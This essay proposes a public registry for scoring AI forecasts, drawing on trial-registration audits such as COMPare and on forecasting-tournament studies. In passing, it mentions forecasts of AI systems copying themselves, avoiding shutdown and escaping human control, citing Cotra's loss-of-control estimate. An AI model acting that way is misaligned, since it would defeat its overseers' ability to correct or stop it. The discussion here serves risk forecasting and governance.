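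Conditional forecasts can also mislead readers who want to know whether a policy works. Alexander points out that a party might win an election because the economy is already bad, so a forecast of a bad economy if the party wins doesn't mean that the party would cause it. Suppose a government will introduce strict AI safety rules only if there is a near-disaster. Without a near-disaster, the risk of a real disaster is 1 percent. After a near-disaster, it is 5 percent without the rules and 3 percent with them. An honest forecaster would put the risk at 3 percent if the rules are introduced and 1 percent if they aren't, so the rules would appear to triple the risk even though they cut it from 5 percent to 3 percent.

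Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, suggest asking what would happen if the government introduced the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. This removes the confusion, but the forecast can then be checked only if the government does act immediately. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is studying the problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload an old game, change one decision and see the effect. That can show whether a forecaster understands cause and effect in the game, but this skill may not carry over to AI policy.

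A registry can still check whether people revise their forecasts as they said they would. If Ana says her estimate of epidemic risk would rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent after a certain test result, the registry should ask her again when that result arrives. If she still says 0.3 percent, she should explain why. Readers can use her answers to judge how seriously to take her other conditional forecasts, though the answers don't show which estimate is right.

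### Indicators that both sides accept

Another approach is to find events in the next few years that would change people's minds about the distant future. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median worried participant spent 31. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100.

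The worried group's median fell from 25 percent at the start to 20 percent at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of participants, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 percent.

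The reason is partly mathematical. Forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise, so the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, must average to zero. In the report's example, a worried participant puts the risk at 25 percent and thinks a certain event has a 20 percent chance of happening. If it happens, the participant's estimate of the risk falls to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7 percent. The weighted average is still 25 percent. A single question can therefore change an estimate a lot in the less likely case and still have little effect on average.

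The two sides also cared about different evidence. The worried participants would learn most from progress in making AI systems follow human intentions. The sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of AI seeking power or helping to create lethal technology. Neither side expected the economic effects of AI to change its mind much. A registry should therefore keep a list of indicators for each side and record in advance how much each person expects each result to change their mind.

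The two groups also disagreed less about the long term than the headline numbers suggest. The worried group gave a 40 percent chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, such as a huge fall in population or well-being, and the sceptics gave 30 percent. Much of their dispute was about timing. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics. Indicators for 2030 can test whether events are moving towards the earlier date, but they provide little evidence about the later one.

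Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest measuring how useful an indicator is before anyone knows the result. Forecasters estimate the risk if the indicator event happens and if it doesn't. The difference between the two average estimates is then divided by the average standard deviation, which measures how much forecasters disagree within each case. Suppose the average estimate of a disaster is 12 percent if an AI system passes a certain test and 4 percent if it fails, with standard deviations of 3 points and 1 point. The ratio is 8/2 = 4. For an irrelevant event, such as a baseball result, it would be close to zero. This is a good way to discard useless questions, but it measures only whether forecasters think an indicator matters, and they could all be wrong.

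### Scoring by agreement

A registry could also score people on how well they predict each other, which gives immediate scores even for questions about extinction. In reciprocal scoring, the organisers divide skilled forecasters into two teams, and each person predicts the median forecast of the other team. If everyone expects the others to work hard and answer honestly, the best strategy is to do the same.

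In an experiment, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned people to this method, to ordinary scoring against real outcomes, or to a control group with neither. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the control group. This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder. But the experiment could use only questions with known answers, so it doesn't show that the method works for forecasts about 2100.

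Scoring people on how well they predict the superforecasters' answers also rewards them for sharing a common mistake. Under this method, someone who gave AI a 15 percent chance of an olympiad gold medal by 2025 would have done best to copy the superforecasters' 2.3 percent. That answer would have scored very well against the superforecasters' forecasts in 2022 and very badly against the outcome in 2025. Karger and colleagues acknowledge in their report on existential risk that agreement between teams is "no guarantee of truth".

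Another problem is that a person has reason to ignore private information, because the other team's forecast won't reflect it. The proposed solution is to use large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. But large teams don't help with an AI company's unreleased test results, which may be some of the most important information about AI risk, because outsiders don't have access to them.

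The 2022 tournament used this method to reward its long-term forecasts. The people who were best at predicting others' answers also gave the lowest estimates of AI risk. They may have been better forecasters, or just closer to the typical view in a group that included many sceptics. Later scores against real outcomes showed no such pattern. A registry could publish agreement scores as a measure of how well people understand each other's views, but it should never combine them with accuracy scores.

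### What a risk entry should contain

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026, in Planned Obsolescence, include a rare example of a dated risk prediction with a number and a definition. She gave a 0.5 percent chance of "unrecoverable loss of control" by 31 December 2026. She defined this as a group of AI systems operating outside anyone's control and able to withstand even a highly coordinated US military effort to stop it. This is much clearer than "AI might escape", but the entry doesn't name anyone to decide whether it has happened. An adjudicator would also have to judge whether a military effort would fail, possibly before anyone had tried one.

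A risk entry needs everything that other entries need, plus four things:

- **A harm threshold that people can observe.** The 2023 study counted a collapse of civilisation as an existential catastrophe only if it lasted at least a million years. That may express what the participants cared about, but no adjudicator could apply it. Deaths or financial losses within a fixed period are easier to count.
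- **The mitigation assumed.** The biological study's estimate changed from 1.25 to 0.4 percent depending on the safeguards. A forecast that doesn't say which safeguards it assumes could mean either.
- **The counterfactual.** The entry has to say how adjudicators will decide whether AI made a difference. Criminals may use a chatbot to write emails in an attack that would have succeeded anyway.
- **The incident source.** Victims may hide an attack or not know that AI was involved, so the entry must name who will investigate and how long the registry will wait for evidence.

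The following entry is invented:

| Field | Ana's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | At least one cyberattack that depends on AI will reach the harm threshold in 2028 |
| Harm threshold | Ten deaths or $1 billion in direct losses from a single attack |
| Mitigation assumed | Whether US law requires developers to test new models for hacking ability by 1 July 2027 |
| Probabilities | 25% that the law is in force; 2.5% chance of an attack if it is and 4.5% if it isn't; 4% overall |
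| Counterfactual | Investigators conclude that the attack would probably have failed, or done less than half the damage, without AI |
| Incident source | Published findings of national cybersecurity agencies |
| Fallback | Three investigators named in the entry review the public evidence |
| Deadline | The attack must start in 2028; the registry accepts evidence until 30 June 2030 |
| Linked entries | The number of attacks causing losses above $10 million and above $100 million |

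The registry can check Ana's arithmetic immediately (0.25 × 2.5 + 0.75 × 4.5 = 4). It should also note any change in the rules for reporting attacks, because a new law could make the number of known incidents jump even if the real danger stays the same.

Smaller attacks are more common, so the linked entries for them could supply enough cases for a meaningful score within a few years, while a billion-dollar attack might not happen for decades. But someone who predicts $10 million attacks well won't necessarily predict the largest ones as well, because those may depend on different attackers and weaknesses. The registry should publish a separate score for each size of attack and leave the largest category unscored until it has enough cases.

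## Auditing the record and getting AI companies to take part

Even a well-designed registry will mislead readers if companies misquote their entries in public, and will be of little use if they never file any. Clinical trial registries have had both problems. The most thorough test of misquoting was COMPare, whose researchers checked new papers against the outcomes their authors had named in advance, then asked the journals to publish a correction for every paper that didn't match.

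### The COMPare project

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five journals were publicly listed as endorsing CONSORT, the reporting guideline for trials.

For each trial, one researcher looked for a protocol dated before the trial began and, if there wasn't one, used the registry entry from before that date. The researcher then searched the paper for every outcome. A second person checked the work and a senior academic repeated it. This took one to seven hours per trial. If the authors had declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported and didn't judge the reason.

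Fifty-eight trials (87 percent) had at least one undeclared discrepancy. The papers correctly reported 74 of the 97 primary outcomes, but they left out almost half of the secondary outcomes and added 365 new ones without saying so. The team wrote to the journal about each of the 58 trials.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published | Average delay |
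|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 | – |
| The Lancet | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 | 150 days |
| JAMA | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 | – |
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5, online | None |
| BMJ | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2, online | None |

The journals published 23 letters (40 percent), with a median delay of 99 days and a maximum of 257. The Lancet gave readers two weeks to send a letter about a paper but took an average of five months to publish COMPare's letters. Only one of the 58 papers received a formal correction to its outcomes, and it was in the BMJ.

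The New England Journal had the best record on primary outcomes and published no letters, while Annals had a poor record and published every letter online. An audit should therefore report an organisation's accuracy separately from its response to criticism. It should also show the raw numbers, because the BMJ's 25 percent comes from only four outcomes.

Editors gave several reasons for rejecting the letters. The New England Journal said it lacked the space to report every outcome, and that any interested reader could compare a paper with its protocol. Goldacre and colleagues replied that papers had added an average of 5.4 undeclared outcomes, and that the comparison could take seven hours. The journal also said "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". JAMA complained that the letters were repetitive and vague, so the team rewrote the later ones to list every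 misreported outcome, but JAMA didn't publish those either.

Annals argued in a long critique that early plans can be wrong and that prespecification is "not an altar at which to worship". That is a good reason to allow changes, but CONSORT already allows them if authors declare them. Annals also preferred protocols to registry entries, which it said were often outdated or vague. But none of its five trials had a public protocol from before the trial started, so readers could check only the registry.

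In a companion paper, also called *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed replies from 20 teams of authors. Eight teams acknowledged a specific discrepancy. One team blamed a word limit for not fully describing two of its three primary outcomes, although its paper included 16 undeclared extra outcomes. Another objected that COMPare had counted each time point as a separate outcome, which gave its paper 21 undeclared outcomes. CONSORT does treat time points separately, because authors could otherwise choose the most flattering one. But the objection is a fair criticism of the error totals, which are easier to inflate than the share of trials with an error, since one careless registry entry can produce 21 errors.

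A trial researcher raised a different objection in the comments on Retraction Watch's *Top journals give mixed response to learning published trials didn't proceed as planned*, asking whether Alexander Fleming should have kept quiet about penicillin because he hadn't planned to find it. Another reader replied that a lucky result can look real unless people know how many tests the researcher ran. COMPare answered that authors can report whatever they find if they label it as unplanned.

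COMPare's main weakness was judging these disputes itself. The New England Journal gave reporters a list of six errors it said COMPare had made in assessing one trial, and COMPare's team concluded that the journal was wrong about all six. The team admitted two mistakes among 756 discrepancies. It published its coding sheets, so anyone can check them, but a ruling from an outside panel would have been more convincing.

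### An audit for AI predictions

COMPare started from published papers, so it couldn't detect trials that nobody had published. A prediction registry needs to search in both directions. Auditors who start from the entries can find forecasts that a company has stopped mentioning, and those who start from public claims can find "successes" that the company never registered. The audit could work as follows:

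1. Before each audit, the registry publishes its sampling rules. Auditors draw entries at random from those past their deadlines, with a minimum number from each organisation. They also collect every claim of a successful prediction from a fixed list of sources over a fixed six weeks.
2. They find the first registered version of each prediction and any declared amendments.
3. Two auditors separately compare that version with what the organisation now says. They mark it as accurate, changed with a declaration, changed without one, left out, or never registered.
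4. The registry sends the author the coding sheet and allows 14 days for a reply.
5. It publishes the finding and the reply together on the entry's page. If the two sides disagree about a fact, a panel that took no part in the audit decides.
6. It reports error rates by organisation, with the raw numbers, the margin of error and how many errors made the organisation look better.

COMPare needed the journals' permission to reach their readers. A registry can publish its findings on its own pages, so nobody can reject them or delay them for months.

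Suppose an invented company, Larch, registered a forecast in January 2027 and claimed success a year later.

| | First registered version | Larch's claim in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Version 2 of a programming benchmark | Version 2 of the same benchmark |
| System | On public sale by 31 December 2027 | On public sale since November 2027 |
| Attempts | One per task | Best of five per task |
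| Score | At least 80 percent | 83 percent, "above our forecast" |

The auditors find in the technical report that the model scored 76 percent with one attempt, so they mark the claim as changed without a declaration. Larch replies that the best of five attempts is more realistic because its customers usually run the model several times. This may be true, but Larch could have proposed a new question before the test. The registry publishes the reply and keeps the finding.

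If Larch then corrects its announcement, the page shows the correction, but the error still counts in Larch's rate. Otherwise, a company could misquote its forecasts freely and fix only the errors that auditors happened to catch.

The auditors also draw 20 of the 200 Larch entries that were due in 2027 and compare them with the company's annual review. Larch reported 12 accurately, changed three without disclosing it and left out five. Its error rate is 40 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 22 to 61 percent. A rival with three errors in 20 has a rate of 15 percent. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15 percent of the time, so one audit of this size can't support a ranking.

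The direction of the errors may reveal more. If seven of Larch's eight errors make its forecasts look better, carelessness is a poor explanation, because the chance that seven or more of eight random errors would favour the company is only about 3.5 percent.

These audits would need few staff. If each took seven hours, the most that COMPare needed for a trial, 500 audits a year would take 3,500 hours, or about two full-time jobs.

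### What made trial registration stick, and where it leaked

Trial registration spread quickly once researchers needed it to publish. One month after the journal editors' policy took effect, ClinicalTrials.gov held 73 percent more trials than it had before the policy, according to figures in ICMJE's *Update on Trials Registration*. The policy worked partly because the leading journals acted together, so researchers who hadn't registered a trial couldn't simply take it to another journal of equal standing.

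But journals didn't always enforce the rule. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration policy* examined trials in ten specialty journals and found that 10 percent were unregistered. Nearly a quarter of the registered trials were registered late, most of them after investigators could have seen data on the primary outcome. Unregistered trials also reported favourable findings more often. More recent studies cited in *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* found that 58.6 percent of rheumatology trials and 69 percent of trials from Switzerland were registered on time.

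The 2007 US law succeeded most clearly where companies needed something from the regulator. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval of neuropsychiatric drugs* compared trials behind approved drugs before and after the law applied. The share of trials registered rose from 64 to 100 percent, and the share with results on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from 10 to 100 percent. The later group had only 41 trials, all supporting approved uses, so these figures provide little information about drugs that companies abandoned.

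Compliance is much lower among trials in general. FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6 percent of trials that very likely fell under the law and were past their deadlines had no results on the site. In March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The agency's head, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, a post on an FDA law blog, Wicks and Clissold (2026) wrote that in their experience the usual causes were missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who was responsible. Neither Makary nor Wicks and Clissold gave figures for how often each happens, but reminders and a named contact are easy ways to deal with unintentional failures to report.

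The FDA has been very reluctant to use its power to fine violators. As of April 2026, it had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 but only eight formal notices since 2021, according to Wicks and Clissold. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed no fine against any of the eight recipients. In October 2026, the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*).

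Outsiders have tried to add pressure by making violations visible. The Bennett Institute's website *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, run from Oxford, lists overdue trials, ranks their sponsors and calculates the fines the government could have imposed. The institute built it because the FDA didn't publicly track compliance. The campaign group UAEM used the data to contact 39 sponsors with many missing results. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that these sponsors' compliance rose by an average of 2.17 percent between December 2025 and March 2026. There was no comparison group, so this small gain might have happened without the outreach.

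UAEM had also petitioned the FDA. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but refused to commit to fines.

Europe's newer system has similar gaps. Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* describes a study of the first 234 trials due to report under rules that took effect in 2022. Sponsors had reported 116 on time and 20 late, and had made no substantive results public for the other 98. The researchers also found 47 supposed results documents that lacked data on a primary outcome, the number of participants, or both, and apparently nobody had checked them. A prediction registry that only checked whether companies had filed something would have the same weakness.

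The European Medicines Agency responded within months by sending automatic reminders and showing national regulators which of their trials had overdue results. But TranspariMED's *European Medicines Agency takes rapid action on missing clinical trial results* notes that the public still couldn't see those compliance figures, and that the agency had no system for checking the quality of the results.

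### Who has comparable leverage over AI companies

Experience with clinical trial registries suggests that companies comply best when someone checks the registry before giving them something they want. But in most countries AI companies don't need a regulator's approval to release a model, and no single institution can do what medical journal editors did when they refused to publish unregistered trials.

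The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring AI companies to forecast. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, a company divides each serious risk into tiers and describes them in a safety framework. The framework must estimate when the company reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimates can be date ranges or probability distributions, and they can draw on surveys or joint forecasts with other companies. The company must give its reasons, assumptions and uncertainties. When it updates the framework, it must provide a dated log of what changed and why.

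This covers much of what a registry needs, but the code doesn't require companies to publish the estimates. Companies must give the full framework to the European Commission's AI Office, while the public gets at most a summary from which companies can remove sensitive commercial information. Each company also defines its own tiers, so two companies' estimates may refer to different abilities. A date range without a stated probability can't be scored properly.

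The AI Office could fix much of this by asking every company for probabilities on the same few questions and keeping the first version of each answer. Companies could agree to let it publish the answers after a year or two. The AI Act's fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, apply to breaches of the Act, not to poor forecasts under a voluntary code.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, report serious safety incidents to the state, and send it summaries of their assessments of the risks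 from using models internally. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Documents produced under the act could supply outcomes for a registry, but the act doesn't require developers to forecast those outcomes, so lawmakers would have to add that duty.

Organisations that test AI models may have more immediate leverage. Companies want independent scores because customers trust them more than the companies' own. The main testing groups could adopt the journals' method by agreeing to publish a model's score only if its developer had registered a forecast before the test. This would work only if the groups acted together, and the public would lose independent results for any company that refused. The groups should still test such models for dangerous abilities, and could mark those results "no forecast registered" instead of withholding them.

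Governments are large buyers of AI and could require companies to register their predictions as a term of their contracts. News organisations could ask for the original entry whenever a company says it predicted something. If no entry exists, they could report that, though the company could still make the claim elsewhere.

### Predictions before training

OpenAI has shown that a company can forecast a model's abilities before training it. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two such forecasts, including one of the model's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI fitted a curve to the losses of smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, then extended it to predict GPT-4's loss. The prediction was very close to the actual loss.

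The other was for HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. It registered its predictions before training finished, using only information from before training began. The report shows an accurate prediction for one group and says the predictions for the other five were almost as good, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

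In the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training large models, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. No leading company appears to do this publicly and regularly. OpenAI published even its GPT-4 predictions only along with the results, so outsiders couldn't tell when it had made them or whether it had made others that failed. A sealed entry for each prediction would have established when OpenAI made it, and a published count of the entries would have shown whether any failed predictions were missing.

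Anthropic's 2024 *Responsible Scaling Policy* also called for informal forecasts of how much further training might improve a model's results on tests for dangerous abilities. Companies evidently find such predictions useful for their own planning, but it is harder to persuade them to let outsiders check the predictions.

### Reasons companies might refuse

A forecast can give away trade secrets. If a company suddenly predicts a large jump on a hacking test, rivals may infer that it has begun a major training run. Sealing the entry hides the number, but rivals could still learn something from seeing that the company filed one. Companies should all answer the same questions on the same dates each quarter, whether or not they are training anything new. The questions should cover what a model will be able to do, not how the company will build it.

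Forecasts from a leading AI company could also move markets, for example by making shares in chipmakers and software firms rise sharply. Interviews with executives can already have this effect, and they are often based on less information. The registry can reduce unfair advantages by releasing all new entries at a set time when markets are closed. It must also ban anyone who can read sealed entries from trading in the affected companies.

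Legal risk is a more serious concern. US securities law protects many forward-looking statements by listed companies if they include meaningful warnings, but this protection doesn't cover initial public offerings. A company preparing to sell shares for the first time may therefore have good reason to seal or delay its forecasts.

Leaders may say less if they know that somebody will score their predictions. Losing a few boasts would do no harm, but their warnings are valuable because they see systems that outsiders can't. The registry should penalise a company only for hiding, altering or misquoting a forecast, never for getting one wrong. Clinical trial regulators similarly don't fine a company because its drug failed. This rule won't stop journalists from mocking bad forecasts, though, and some executives will become more guarded. The registry could measure the effect by counting how many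 specific, dated predictions leaders make before and after their companies join. If the number drops sharply, the registry could rely more on anonymous forecasts from employees.

Companies may also steer results towards their own predictions, though secret tasks and questions written by outsiders limit this. A company that has said its next model won't be able to help with cyberattacks has a reason not to test it very hard, so outside testers should resolve predictions about danger. But some steering would be welcome. If a company predicts no serious safety incidents and then works harder to prevent them, the forecast becomes a less useful test of foresight, but the public is safer.

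Taking part would cost large companies little compared with what they spend on training, but it could be more of a burden for small ones. A commenter on Retraction Watch complained that ClinicalTrials.gov's reviewers wanted data even for abandoned outcomes, which was hard on individual researchers running small studies. A registry could require entries only from the largest developers and make them optional for everyone else.

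### Who should run it and who should pay

For clinical trials in the United States, the National Library of Medicine runs the registry, the FDA enforces the registration law, and an outside group at Oxford tracks how well both are working. An AI registry should also divide such jobs among separate organizations. A university or national library could store the entries, since it has experience preserving records and doesn't sell AI products. Independent panels could resolve the predictions, and a separate group could run the audits. Neither AI companies nor companies that sell forecasts should control any of these bodies.

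TranspariMED reports that the United States spends up to $14.5 million a year on reviewing trial results. ClinicalTrials.gov had more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. A registry with a few thousand AI predictions would need far fewer reviewers. The registry's own tests of AI models could easily cost more than everything else it does, so it should budget for them separately.

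Government grants would be the simplest source of money, although a government that promotes its own AI industry may not welcome embarrassing results. Companies could pay a levy based on revenue into a common fund, so that none could threaten to withdraw its support over a bad audit.

FrontierMath shows why funding needs clear rules. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to develop the benchmark and had access to most of its problems. Epoch AI didn't disclose the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model's high score. Epoch AI later admitted that it should have been more open. This damaged trust in the result, whether or not anyone cheated. A registry should publish every grant and contract when it signs them, and no funder should see test questions early.

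Charitable money can bring a different bias. Open Philanthropy, which has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI, has funded the Forecasting Research Institute and other work on AI forecasting. A sceptic could reasonably ask who chose the questions, even though the funding doesn't make the forecasts wrong. The registry should therefore invite proposed questions from both people who expect rapid progress and people who don't, choose among the usable ones at random, and publish those it rejects with the reasons.

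The registry's staff shouldn't enter forecasts or own shares in AI companies. Every year, outsiders should repeat a random sample of its audits, including some in which the staff found nothing wrong, and publish the error rate. The registry should also file its audit plans as public entries and declare any departures from them. COMPare declared such a departure when it added two outcomes that weren't in its original protocol.
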